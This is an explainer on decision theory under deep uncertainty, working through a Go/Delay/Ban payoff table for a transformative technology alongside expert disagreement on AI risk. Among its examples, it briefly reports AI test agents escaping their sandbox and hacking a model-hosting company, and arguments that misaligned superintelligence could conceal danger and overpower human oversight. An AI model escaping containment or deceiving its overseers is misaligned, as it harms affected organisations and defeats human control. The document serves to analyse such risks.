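# Choosing under deep uncertainty about transformative technology: payoff tables, decision rules and small probabilities of large stakes

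## What a payoff table is and what makes uncertainty deep

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on something the chooser does not know. Its basic tool is the payoff table, a grid with one row for each possible action and one column for each way the world might be. A farmer can use a payoff table to pick a crop before the rains come. A government can use one to decide about a technology that could transform the world, but this is harder because there is no long record of how often such technologies turn out well.

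Each row of a payoff table is an *option*, and each column is a *scenario*, which decision theorists usually call a state of nature. The scenarios must form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Each cell contains a *payoff*, a number for how good the outcome is when that option meets that scenario. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write C for the set of options, S for the set of scenarios and w(c, s) for the payoff of option c in scenario s. The true scenario is s\*. The decision-maker would like to pick the option with the highest w(c, s\*) but cannot, because they don't know which scenario is s\*.

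### A government with three options

Suppose a government controls whether its country deploys a transformative technology. It can choose Go (deploy now), Delay (spend ten years on safety work first) or Ban. It does not know how hard the technology is to make safe. In the Easy scenario, the technology is safe without more work. In Workable, it is safe only after more work, and in Hard, it stays unsafe throughout the government's planning period. Payoffs run from 0 (a catastrophe) to 100.

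| Option | Easy | Workable | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 85 | 80 | 20 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are illustrative, not based on measurements or forecasts, and another author could defend different ones. Going ahead gets the full value if the technology was safe all along and loses everything otherwise. Delay gives up ten years of benefits, which lowers its score by 15 points in Easy, but it preserves most of the value in Workable. In Hard, the ten years of work fail, but Delay still scores 20 because the government might see this in time and hold back. Ban scores 40 in every case because the world carries on without the technology.

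If the government had a probability for each scenario, it could calculate each option's *expected value* by multiplying each of the option's payoffs by the probability of the matching scenario and adding the results.

EV(c) = p(Easy) × w(c, Easy) + p(Workable) × w(c, Workable) + p(Hard) × w(c, Hard)

With a probability of one third for each scenario, Go comes to 100/3, or about 33. Delay comes to (85 + 80 + 20)/3, or about 62, and Ban to 40. The usual advice is then to take Delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of the theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility", where utility is a number for how good an outcome is, as the payoffs are here. (The calculation uses the same three probabilities in every row, so it takes for granted that the government's choice does not itself change the odds.)

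Delay will produce a result of 85, 80 or 20, never its expected value of 62. Someone who faces thousands of similar choices can expect their average result to be close to the expected value, which is the most obvious reason to care about it. A government making a single decision about one technology can't rely on this averaging, and it also needs a source for the probabilities.

### Risk and uncertainty

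The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. A fire insurer can estimate how many houses in ten thousand will burn, even though it cannot tell which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which the distribution is unknown, usually, he thought, because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar instances to count.

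Knight's distinction weakens the case for expected value less than people sometimes suppose, because he qualified it almost at once. He wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. People express their opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials and then treat it like any other probability. He added that sensible people seldom regard a case as wholly isolated, since life brings other choices of similar size, except when a decision stakes a person's whole fortune or life. A decision about a technology that might end in catastrophe looks a lot like that exception.

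So Knight gives some support to a government that would make its best guess at the probabilities and calculate from it. But he was describing an individual who acts on his own opinion. A government acts for many people and has many advisers, and if their guesses differ widely, it has to decide whose to use in the calculation.

### How far apart the guesses are

On artificial intelligence they are very far apart. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind current AI. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published in *Fortune* on 1 October 2026. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned.

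Less than six weeks later, Paul Christiano gave a public lecture in Toronto. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) dates the lecture to 9 November. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the transcript in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could not stop them.

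Christiano acknowledged that he had no quantitative model for this claim, and no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past events, to show whether the probability was 10% or 50%. He said any figure expresses somebody's subjective opinion. This is very close to Knight's reason for calling a situation uncertain. He still estimated that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". Infobae also reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

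These opinions lead to different choices in the payoff table, although neither man has endorsed the table and a takeover is only one way for a technology to be unsafe. Someone with LeCun's confidence would give Easy a probability near 1, which makes Go worth close to 100 and Delay about 85. Christiano's coin flip gives Easy a probability of 0.5, so Go is worth 50. Delay is then worth between 52.5 and 82.5, depending on how the other half divides between Workable and Hard, so it is better than Go in every case. With Christiano's 15% for Workable and Hard together, Go is worth 85 and Delay at most about 84, so Go is slightly better. His two figures do not contradict each other, since the coin flip is conditional on the fastest possible development and the 15% is not, but a government that used only one of them would choose a different policy from a government that used only the other.

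The two men disagree even when they look at the same event. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the episode went almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not aim to take over fully. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them "were leaky and horribly designed". More facts about the incident would probably not resolve the disagreement, because the two differ on what such an incident is evidence for.

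Some of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from differences in wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked two similar-sounding questions. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. But Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when everyone has the same definitions and information. People with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

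### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts call this condition *deep uncertainty*. Most of them use a definition that goes back to another RAND study, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). Under this definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key unknowns, and how to value the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the methods that grew out of this work, keeps the same three parts.

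Disagreement about any one of the three can change the government's choice. LeCun and Christiano, discussed above, disagree about probabilities. Advisers might also disagree about models. Delay's score of 80 in Workable assumes that ten years of safety work finds the solution and that the government then applies it. An adviser who thinks the work would stall, and that the government would deploy anyway, would change that score to 0. If each scenario has a probability of one third, the expected value of Delay then falls from about 62 to 35, and Ban wins with 40. A citizen might accept every factual claim in the table but disagree about values. If this citizen thinks life without the technology is perfectly good, they might score Ban at 70, which beats Delay's original 62 at the same probabilities.

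People can disagree about the columns too. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview published by the French newspaper *Libération* on 4 October 2026, the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that much of the debate he had witnessed belongs to science fiction. Someone who agrees may object to including a column for an AI catastrophe in a serious table, whatever probability it is given.

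Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, lists terms that different fields use for related ideas: "ambiguity" in decision theory, "Knightian uncertainty" in macroeconomics, "deep uncertainty" in climate science and "model uncertainty" in several disciplines. Dominitz and Manski treat the first three as synonyms, meaning that the decision-maker has a list of scenarios but puts no probabilities on them. The RAND definition is broader because it also includes disagreements about models and values, and it fits the dispute about AI better.

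Some knowledge is still possible under deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues argue that some inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value. Dominitz and Manski warn against both "incredible certitude", which is a firm belief about the true scenario without a credible basis, and nihilism, which is throwing away credible information and treating everything as possible. The first error can lead people to plan for only one forecast. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy carefully optimised for a best guess may fail when a surprise comes, and they prefer one that does reasonably well across many plausible futures.

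### Choosing in two steps

Decision theory has a procedure for choosing without agreed probabilities, which Dominitz and Manski set out in two steps. The first is to discard every dominated option, meaning one that some other option matches in every scenario and beats in at least one. Nearly all researchers accept this step, provided that finding the dominated options takes no effort. Which options are dominated depends on the list of scenarios. If the government struck Workable and Hard from its table, Go would dominate both of its rivals and would be chosen without any discussion of safety.

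With all three columns in place, the first step removes no options. Go is best in Easy, Delay in Workable and Ban in Hard, and an option that is strictly best in at least one state cannot be dominated. This is normal. Dominitz and Manski quote a 1967 textbook in which the statistician Thomas Ferguson called cases where one rule is best whatever the true state of nature "rare and uninteresting".

The second step is to choose among the remaining options. No rule for doing this is uniquely correct, and Dominitz and Manski think there are at most reasonable ones. A decision-maker can assign subjective probabilities to the scenarios and maximise expected value. The best-known rules that don't use probabilities are maximin, which picks the option whose worst payoff is highest, and minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best payoff available in the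 same scenario.

The two economists are wary of subjective probabilities that have no credible basis, and Manski has long argued for minimax regret. But they do not say that decision theory proves one rule more intelligent than another, and a defender of expected value can still argue, as Knight did, that a person facing a single choice will act on some estimate of the odds anyway. That argument is strong for one person but much weaker for a government if some of its advisers would put a probability of 0.5 into the formula and others would put nearly 1.

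The analyst therefore starts by listing the options, scenarios and payoffs, then looks for an option that is best or nearly best in every scenario, and checks whether the choice itself changes the odds. The next step is to choose among the remaining options, first without probabilities and then with ranges of probabilities. After that, the analyst considers when to act, what rivals will do, and how much weight to give a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss.

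## Listing the options, dividing the future into scenarios and scoring the outcomes

Most of decision theory begins with a finished payoff table. In the running example, somebody first had to decide that the government had three options, that the unknown that mattered was how hard the technology would be to make safe, and that a ban was worth 40. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) calls this work structuring, as opposed to choosing. Philosophers and economists have written far more about choosing, and most of the advice on structuring comes from engineers and policy analysts who plan things like reservoirs and airports. Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in structuring. The evidence for this is modest, namely that applied researchers put most of their effort into structuring, but it fits the running example, where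 small changes to the table's layout reverse the choice.

### Options

A missing row can make a poor option look best. If the government had never thought of Delay, and gave each scenario a probability of one third, it would pick Ban, with an average score of 40, over Go, with 33. It would have no sign that it had passed up an option that averages 62. Helgeson quotes a textbook on the point: "I cannot choose it if I do not think of it". No decision rule can repair the omission, because every rule compares only the rows in the table.

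Plans that depend on later events are easy to overlook. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) treats a person as deciding once and for all, because a single decision can provide for every contingency. "Delay, then deploy if the tests go well and ban if they go badly" therefore counts as one option, with one row in the payoff table.

Helgeson describes a method called Adaptive Policymaking that builds such rows step by step, using Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport as the example. The basic plan was to get more out of the existing runways and start work on a new one. The new runway was certain to make noise, so the plan included insulation or compensation from the start. The airline KLM might move its hub to Paris, so the airport would hedge by attracting other carriers. Managers would also monitor emissions from aircraft using the airport and raise landing fees for the dirtier planes if emissions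 rose by more than 10%.

The government could raise Delay's score of 20 in Hard in the same way, for example by passing a law now that bans the technology after ten years unless it passes an independent test. Delay with this law might score 85, 80 and 35, which dominates plain Delay. But the 35 is only right if a future government would let the ban take effect, so the analyst should score the plan people would actually follow, which may differ from the one they announce.

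Mixtures of options are also options. A fair coin toss between Go and Ban has expected payoffs of 70, 20 and 20 in the three scenarios, and Delay dominates it with 85, 80 and 20. A coin toss between Delay and Ban (62.5, 60 and 30) is not dominated. Partial deployment needs its own scores because its payoffs may not be an average of those for full deployment and a ban. Someone who splits their savings between two funds gets the average of the two returns, but a country that deploys an unsafe technology in half its regions may get the whole catastrophe.

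### Scenarios

The scenarios must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur, and a simple choice may need only two. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus to an appointment, where the two scenarios are heavy traffic and light traffic.

Overlaps are a common mistake. Suppose the government adds a fourth column, "a rival deploys first", beside Easy, Workable and Hard. A rival could deploy first in any of those three, so two columns could be true at once and nobody could say which cell held the result. The remedy is to combine the two questions, which gives six columns: Easy with and without a rival, and so on. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number, and ten of them would turn three columns into 3,072. The analyst has to decide which distinctions to keep. (It also helps to pick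 scenarios whose odds do not depend on the option.)

The most useful test for whether two possible futures need separate columns is whether the ranking of the options changes between them. A technology that becomes safe after four years of work and one that needs nine can share the Workable column, since Delay ranks first for both. Workable and Hard need separate columns because the best option changes from Delay to Ban.

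Helgeson describes a way to draw the lines between scenarios by working backwards from a policy, which water planners call a bottom-up approach. In an example based on Boston's reservoirs, the policy was to leave the system as it was, and the goal was a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. Analysts modelled how rainfall and temperature affect the supply and found the climates in which the system would miss that goal. This split the future into two scenarios, "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then had to estimate only the odds of those two scenarios, instead of forecasting the region's climate in detail.

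The resulting partition depends on the policy the analyst starts from. If the government's goal is a payoff of at least 40, Go fails in Workable and Hard, so an analyst who starts from Go will separate Easy from the other two scenarios. Delay fails only in Hard, so an analyst who starts from Delay will separate Hard from the other two. The government needs both divisions, which give the running table its three columns. Helgeson acknowledges that starting from one policy can bias the comparison, and reports that one possible reply is to repeat the exercise from several policies and look at the problem in each form.

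Large problems need a computer to divide the future into scenarios. Helgeson cites Groves and Lempert's study of water supply in southern California, which compared 24 strategies using a model with 16 uncertain inputs. They started from the strategy that looked best on the state's demand projections, and counted it as failing in any future where another strategy was cheaper by more than a set amount. An algorithm then searched the simulated futures for simple regions with many failures. Groves and Lempert chose two, which they named "Soft Landing" (the strategy builds too much) and "Rapid Growth" (it builds too little), and put the remaining futures in a separate column. The two regions use only three of the 16 inputs, so people can understand them. But they contain only 75% of the failures, and the strategy did well enough in nearly 40% of the futures inside them.

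### What merging hides

Each column covers a range of futures, which the analyst has to reduce to one number per option. How the analyst does this can matter a lot, as the running table shows. Suppose an adviser finds three scenarios too many and merges Workable and Hard into one column called Unsafe. The adviser could give each option either the worse of its two old payoffs or their average.

| Option | Easy | Unsafe (worst payoff) | Unsafe (average payoff) |
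|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 85 | 20 | 50 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With average payoffs, Delay beats Ban in the Unsafe scenario by 50 to 40. With worst payoffs, Delay is no longer best in any scenario. A reader who looks for the winner in each scenario would then see only Go and Ban, even though no other option dominates Delay.

The average looks neutral, but it assumes that Workable and Hard are equally likely. If q is the probability of Workable, given that the technology is not already safe, then Delay's score in the merged column should be

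80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q

This is higher than Ban's 40 only if q is above one third. An adviser who thinks safety work has a one-in-five chance of succeeding would enter 32, and Ban would have the highest score in the column. The merged table therefore depends on a probability judgement even though no probability appears in it. A government that avoided probabilities because its advisers disagreed about them would have adopted one without noticing.

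Merging columns leaves each option's expected value unchanged as long as each merged payoff is the average of the old ones weighted by their probabilities, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large*. If each original scenario has a probability of one third, Delay is worth 85/3 + 50 × 2/3, or about 62, as before.

Other rules lack this property. Maximin picks Ban in the original table because its worst payoff, 40, beats Delay's 20 and Go's 0. After merging by averages, Delay's worst payoff is 50 and maximin picks Delay. Merging by worst payoffs would have left maximin's choice alone, but it would have cut Delay's expected value from 62 to 42. Thoma and Weisberg show a similar effect for risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Their example is a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. One version of the theory values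 it at 5/9, but at only 4/9 if someone first lumps the 0 and the 1 together at the value the theory itself gives that pair. An analyst therefore can't safely merge columns before knowing which rule the decision-maker will use. (Splitting has its own danger for anyone who gives every column equal probability, since it adds weight to whatever they split.)

Helgeson describes a trade-off in merging scenarios. A table with fewer columns needs fewer probabilities, so experts can give more credible ones, but each cell then covers a wider mix of outcomes and is harder to score.

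### Small worlds and the scenario nobody listed

Merging is unavoidable because every table simplifies a more detailed one. Savage called the simplified problem a "small world". He gives the example of someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic with friends. The value of owning the racket depends on where the picnic is, so the outcomes that matter are things like swimming with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket while they swim, rather than owning the racket itself.

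The payoffs in the running table have the same weakness. Ban's score of 40 in every column is an average over different outcomes, so Ban is less certain than it looks. A world without the technology could go well, or it could go badly, for instance if a pandemic arrives that the technology would have stopped. A table that divided the future more finely would show this spread.

Savage could not state criteria for choosing a good small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Applying the theory requires people to consider in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn, and to revise their opinions until they are consistent. Binmore argues that this is feasible in a casino but impossible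 in science or finance, and cites the surprise of the 2007–2008 credit crunch as an example. In this respect, a transformative technology seems closer to finance than to a casino.

The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* separates two easily confused problems. Sometimes people cannot say which outcome an option would have in a scenario they have listed. An analyst can often deal with this by splitting the scenario's column into more specific ones. At other times the list of scenarios is incomplete, and something happens that has no column. Analysts usually respond by adding a catch-all column, "something else", which makes the list exhaustive by definition.

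An analyst can't fill in the payoffs in the column for all else in the ordinary way, because nobody has described the scenario it covers. To score Delay in Workable, the analyst imagines ten years of safety work, a solution and a late deployment. In the California study, Groves and Lempert could check how the strategy performed in the column for all else, because they had simulated the futures in it.

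The analyst can still calculate how probable the catch-all would have to be to reverse the choice. Suppose the three listed scenarios are equally likely if the catch-all is set aside. Delay then leads Ban by about 22 points on average across them. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ban can beat Delay by at most 100 points in the catch-all, so the catch-all would need a probability of at least 18% to reverse the choice. Someone who thinks the list covers 95% of the possibilities can ignore it for this comparison. The calculation assumes that every unlisted outcome scores between 0 and 100, which a person who worries about surprises may well reject.

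### Payoffs

The payoffs in the cells can be scored on an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the outcomes, or a cardinal scale, which also gives the relative size of the gaps between them. Dominance needs only the order within each column, and maximin needs only the order across the whole table, but expected value and regret also need the gaps. For example, squaring every payoff in the running table and dividing by 100 keeps the outcomes in the same order. With equal probabilities, however, Ban's expected value falls from 40 to 16 while Go's stays at 33, so Go overtakes Ban.

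Comparing outcomes with gambles is one way to give the gaps between scores a meaning. Binmore recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone with consistent preferences among gambles chooses as if maximising the expected value of some scale. On such a scale, a score of 40 for Ban means that the government values a ban the same as a gamble with a 40% chance of the full benefits and a 60% chance of catastrophe.

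If "catastrophe" means a severe recession, scoring Ban at 40 may be reasonable. If it means that everyone dies, few people would accept the 60% chance of it that this score implies, and someone who would accept at most 1% should score Ban at 99. To keep the table consistent, they would also have to rescore Delay, because losing ten years of benefits is minor compared with extinction and 85 would be far too low.

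The scores also depend on whose welfare counts. A ten-year delay greatly harms people who are old or ill now and may not live to see the benefits. A government that counted only people alive today might lower Delay's scores in Easy and Workable from 85 and 80 to 50 and 45. With equal probabilities, Delay's expected value would then drop to about 38, just below Ban's 40. A government that gave equal weight to everyone who will ever live would raise both scores instead, because ten years is a tiny part of a long future. Further research on the technology would not settle which government is right. Bradley points out that standard theory puts all the uncertainty into the state of the world and leaves out uncertainty about how valuable the outcomes are.

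When people disagree about values, the analyst can make a separate table for each view and see whether the choice changes. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method can reflect several world views and ethical frameworks. The analyst can also score each objective separately. Helgeson describes a study of four reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River, which had to serve hydropower, farming and flood protection for Hanoi. The researchers scored each operating procedure on all three objectives and discarded any that another procedure beat on every one. The remaining procedures traded one objective against another, so the managers still had to decide how to weigh electricity against flood protection, though the researchers did not.

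### A treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares shows how these layout choices work in practice. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building artificial superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction. The treaty's members would not build it and, because nobody knows how close it is, would not materially advance toward it either. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used the treaty to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026).

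Barrett and colleagues describe the decision by the consequences of each error. If nations continue development instead of signing an agreement to halt it, and this is a mistake, the result is extinction. If they halt by mistake, they forgo economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind nations that stay out or break the rules. The paper does not include a payoff table, but these consequences would fit in one with two rows and two columns.

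| Option | Yudkowsky and Soares are right | They are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and halt | Extinction avoided | Benefits lost, possibly to rivals |
| Continue | Extinction | Benefits kept |

The "wrong" column merges very different futures. Barrett and colleagues break the book's argument into four claims, all of which must hold: current techniques can reach superintelligence, its goals would be incompatible with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. If superintelligence is out of reach, a halt sacrifices only the benefits of lesser systems. If it is reachable and safe, the loss is far greater, and Barrett and colleagues mention cures for cancer and fusion power arriving many years late. If it is dangerous but people could contain it or recover from a first disaster, continuing might still do enormous harm, and extra time for safety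 work would be valuable. Giving this column a single score would require odds for each case.

The "right" column also has a gap, because "extinction avoided" assumes that the treaty works. If a country outside the treaty builds superintelligence anyway, people in the member countries die too. Barrett and colleagues note that the case for signing needs two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that it must come now. They say the book argues for these much less fully.

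Some rows are missing too. Barrett and colleagues list several things their analysis leaves out, including action by single nations and training methods that might produce safer systems. They also leave out catastrophes caused by less capable AI, which would need their own columns. For unprecedented systems, they generally advise designing decisions to increase understanding, through iterative development or gradual deployment. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the treaty has to stop gradual steps toward superintelligence, since they argue that a misaligned system would conceal the danger until it was too late. That is a reason to give the gradual option a very low score in one column, but the option still needs a row so that people can debate the score.

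The running table illustrates how a two-way division can leave out a better option. If the only options are Go and Ban and the only scenarios are Easy and Unsafe, the options tie when Easy has a probability of 40%. Advisers could argue for years about whether the true probability is higher or lower. But if Easy stays at 40% and the other 60% is split equally between Workable and Hard, Delay is worth 64, while Go and Ban are worth 40 each.

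## Finding options that are best, or nearly best, in every scenario

If one option is at least as good as another in every scenario, people can agree to prefer it without agreeing on how likely each scenario is. An analyst with a finished table therefore first checks whether any option dominates another in this way. None does in the running table, but Delay is never far behind the best option. The analyst can calculate how far behind it is, and how likely Easy or Hard would have to be for Go or Ban to be the better choice.

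### Weak dominance, strict dominance and superdominance

Ordinary dominance, which allows ties in some scenarios, is also called *weak dominance*. An option *strictly dominates* another if it is better in every scenario. Delay backed by a law requiring an independent test only weakly dominates plain Delay. It scores higher in Hard (35 against 20), but the two tie in Easy and Workable.

One option *superdominates* another if every outcome of the first beats every outcome of the second, including outcomes in different columns. Suppose a poorly enforced ban would cause the country to lose the benefits but leave most of the danger, and so scores 15 in every scenario. Delay superdominates this ban because even delay's worst payoff, 20, is higher than 15.

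The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* uses a slightly weaker version, in which the worst outcome of one option may equal the best outcome of the other. In its example, a magician tosses a coin that might be fair, biased or two-headed. A correct bet wins $1, and anyone who bets on heads gets an extra $1, win or lose. Betting on heads pays $2 or $1, and betting on tails pays $0 or $1, so a player should bet on heads whatever they believe about the coin.

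The reason dominance needs no probabilities is easy to see from the formula for expected value. The difference between options A and B is

EV(A) − EV(B) = the sum over all scenarios of p(s) × [w(A, s) − w(B, s)]

If A dominates B, no bracketed term is negative, so the sum can't be negative either. Adding the law to Delay raises its expected value by 15 × p(Hard). This gain is 5 points for an adviser who thinks the three scenarios are equally likely and almost zero for one who thinks Hard is very unlikely, but it is never negative.

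An adviser who gives Hard a probability of zero sees no gain from the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for Pascal's first argument for believing in God, that a believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise. A strict atheist, who gives God's existence a probability of zero, has no reason to accept the bet. Its *Notes to Pascal's Wager* add that Hájek examined a series of increasingly strong definitions of superdominance and argued that none makes the choice rationally required. This worry seems minor for a government, since an adviser who is certain that Hard is false loses nothing by accepting the law.

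More importantly, the formula uses the same probabilities for both options. If the choice itself changes the odds, an option that is better in every scenario can still be the worse choice. Superdominance avoids this problem because even the worst outcome of the better option beats the best outcome of the other.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage gave the best-known argument for reasoning this way. A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and the result of the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle* and thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

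Savage's sure-thing principle combines two ideas, which Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) separate in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. Savage never made the principle a formal axiom, but he used it to motivate two axioms, which he labelled P2 and P3. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that P3 is equivalent to scenario-by-scenario dominance if the person can rank all the options consistently. P2 is equivalent to a dominance rule for groups of scenarios. Under that rule, if the scenarios are split into two groups and a person would prefer option A whichever group they learned the true scenario was in, they should prefer A now.

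P2 is the more controversial of the two. It implies that if two options have the same payoff in some scenario, the size of that payoff should not affect the choice between them. Maximin, which ranks options by their worst payoffs, violates P2. Suppose Go scores 100 in Easy and 0 in Workable, Ban scores 40 in each, and both options score 40 in Hard. Maximin selects Ban, because Ban's worst payoff is 40 and Go's is 0. If both options score 0 in Hard instead, their worst payoffs are equal and maximin ranks them equally. A cautious person may reply that the payoff in Hard does matter, because it affects how bad the outcome can be under either option.

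Most researchers regard scenario-by-scenario dominance as uncontroversial, but Baccelli and Hartmann think it is debatable. It assumes that an outcome that is better in one scenario is better in all of them, yet an umbrella is worth more in the rain. A payoff table avoids this problem if each number measures how good an outcome is in its own scenario, as in the running table.

Someone who accepts both axioms can combine the two kinds of reasoning, which helps when advisers agree about some probabilities but not others. In Easy, Delay beats Ban by 85 to 40. If the technology is not already safe, Delay still has the higher expected value when safety work has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Advisers who agree that the chance is above one in three can all reject Ban, even if one gives Easy a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%.

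### Stochastic dominance

Sometimes an option is clearly better even though it loses in one of the scenarios. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 31 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A does not dominate B, because B does much better in the third scenario. But A is certain to yield at least 11, while B has only a two-in-three chance of doing so. A's chance of yielding at least 21 is two in three, compared with one in three for B, and only A can yield 31. The two options are equally likely to yield at least 10, at least 20 and at least 30. A therefore *stochastically dominates* B, which means that it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some.

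Rearranging A's payoffs among the equally likely scenarios, in the order 11, 21, 31, gives an option that beats B by one point in every column and so dominates it in the ordinary sense. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses this kind of rearrangement to argue that anyone who rejects dominated options should reject stochastically dominated ones too. The argument assumes that only the payoffs and their probabilities matter, not which scenario delivers which payoff. He also argues more informally that, whatever payoff someone hopes to reach by choosing B, A is at least as likely to reach it.

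Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice in philosophy or economics that violates stochastic dominance, even among rivals to expected utility that allow people to be especially cautious about bad outcomes. His survey covers theories that use probabilities. Minimax regret, which doesn't use them, would choose B here, because B falls at most 11 points short of the better option and A falls up to 19 short.

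Unlike ordinary dominance, stochastic dominance depends on probabilities, but people may not need to agree on them exactly. In this example, A stochastically dominates B whenever the third scenario is no more likely than either of the others. Advisers who agree on that could disagree about everything else and still choose A. If an adviser gave the third scenario a 50% chance, A would no longer stochastically dominate B, because B would be more likely to reach 30.

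The rule is also silent about many choices that seem easy. Tarsney points out that it does not tell a rescuer to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. The second option is slightly more likely to save somebody, and that is enough to prevent stochastic dominance. (He argues that the rule becomes much more demanding once people allow for uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains.)

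The running table has the same difficulty. Only Go can score 100, so any chance of Easy prevents Delay from stochastically dominating Go. Ban always scores 40, so any chance of Hard prevents Delay from stochastically dominating Ban.

### Near-dominance

A less demanding test measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each scenario. This gap is the option's *regret* in that scenario.

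| Option | Easy | Workable | Hard | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Delay | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ban | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

An option is *near-dominant* if its shortfall from the best option stays within a stated small margin in every scenario. Delay is never more than 20 points short, so it is near-dominant for a government that accepts a margin of 20. Adding the law would cut Delay's largest shortfall to 15. A table may contain no near-dominant option. If Delay were unavailable, for example, Go would fall 40 points short in Workable and Hard, and Ban would fall 60 short in Easy.

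Near-dominance limits how far an option's expected value can fall below the best option's, whatever the probabilities of the scenarios. Delay is at most 20 points behind the best option in each scenario, so its expected value is at most 20 points behind too. An adviser who is sure of Easy thinks Delay falls 15 points short, and one who is sure of Hard thinks it falls 20 short. Depending on the probabilities, Go can fall as much as 80 points short and Ban as much as 60.

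Whether 20 points is a small margin depends on what the scale means. On a scale built from gambles, losing 20 points is as bad as trading a 20% chance of the full benefits for a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a reasonable margin would be a small fraction of a point.

The result also depends on which options are in the table. If a new defence scored 75 in Hard, Delay's shortfall there would rise from 20 to 55 and Delay would no longer be near-dominant, even though its own scores had not changed. Adding a third option does not affect whether one option dominates another in the ordinary sense.

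### Break-even probabilities

The next step is to find out how confident someone would have to be in a scenario before another option overtook Delay. It is easiest to start with two scenarios at a time. If a challenger gains G points over Delay in one scenario and loses L points in the other, it has the higher expected value only if the probability of the first scenario is above

L / (G + L)

If Hard is ruled out, Go scores 15 points more than Delay in Easy and 80 fewer in Workable, so it beats Delay only if the probability of Easy is above 80/95, or about 84%. If Workable is ruled out, Go still gains 15 points in Easy but loses only 20 in Hard, so the threshold falls to 20/35, or about 57%. If Easy is ruled out, Ban scores 20 points more than Delay in Hard and 40 fewer in Workable, so it beats Delay only if the probability of Hard is above two thirds.

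These thresholds are still useful with all three scenarios in play. Go has a higher expected value than Delay when

15 × p(Easy) > 80 × p(Workable) + 20 × p(Hard)

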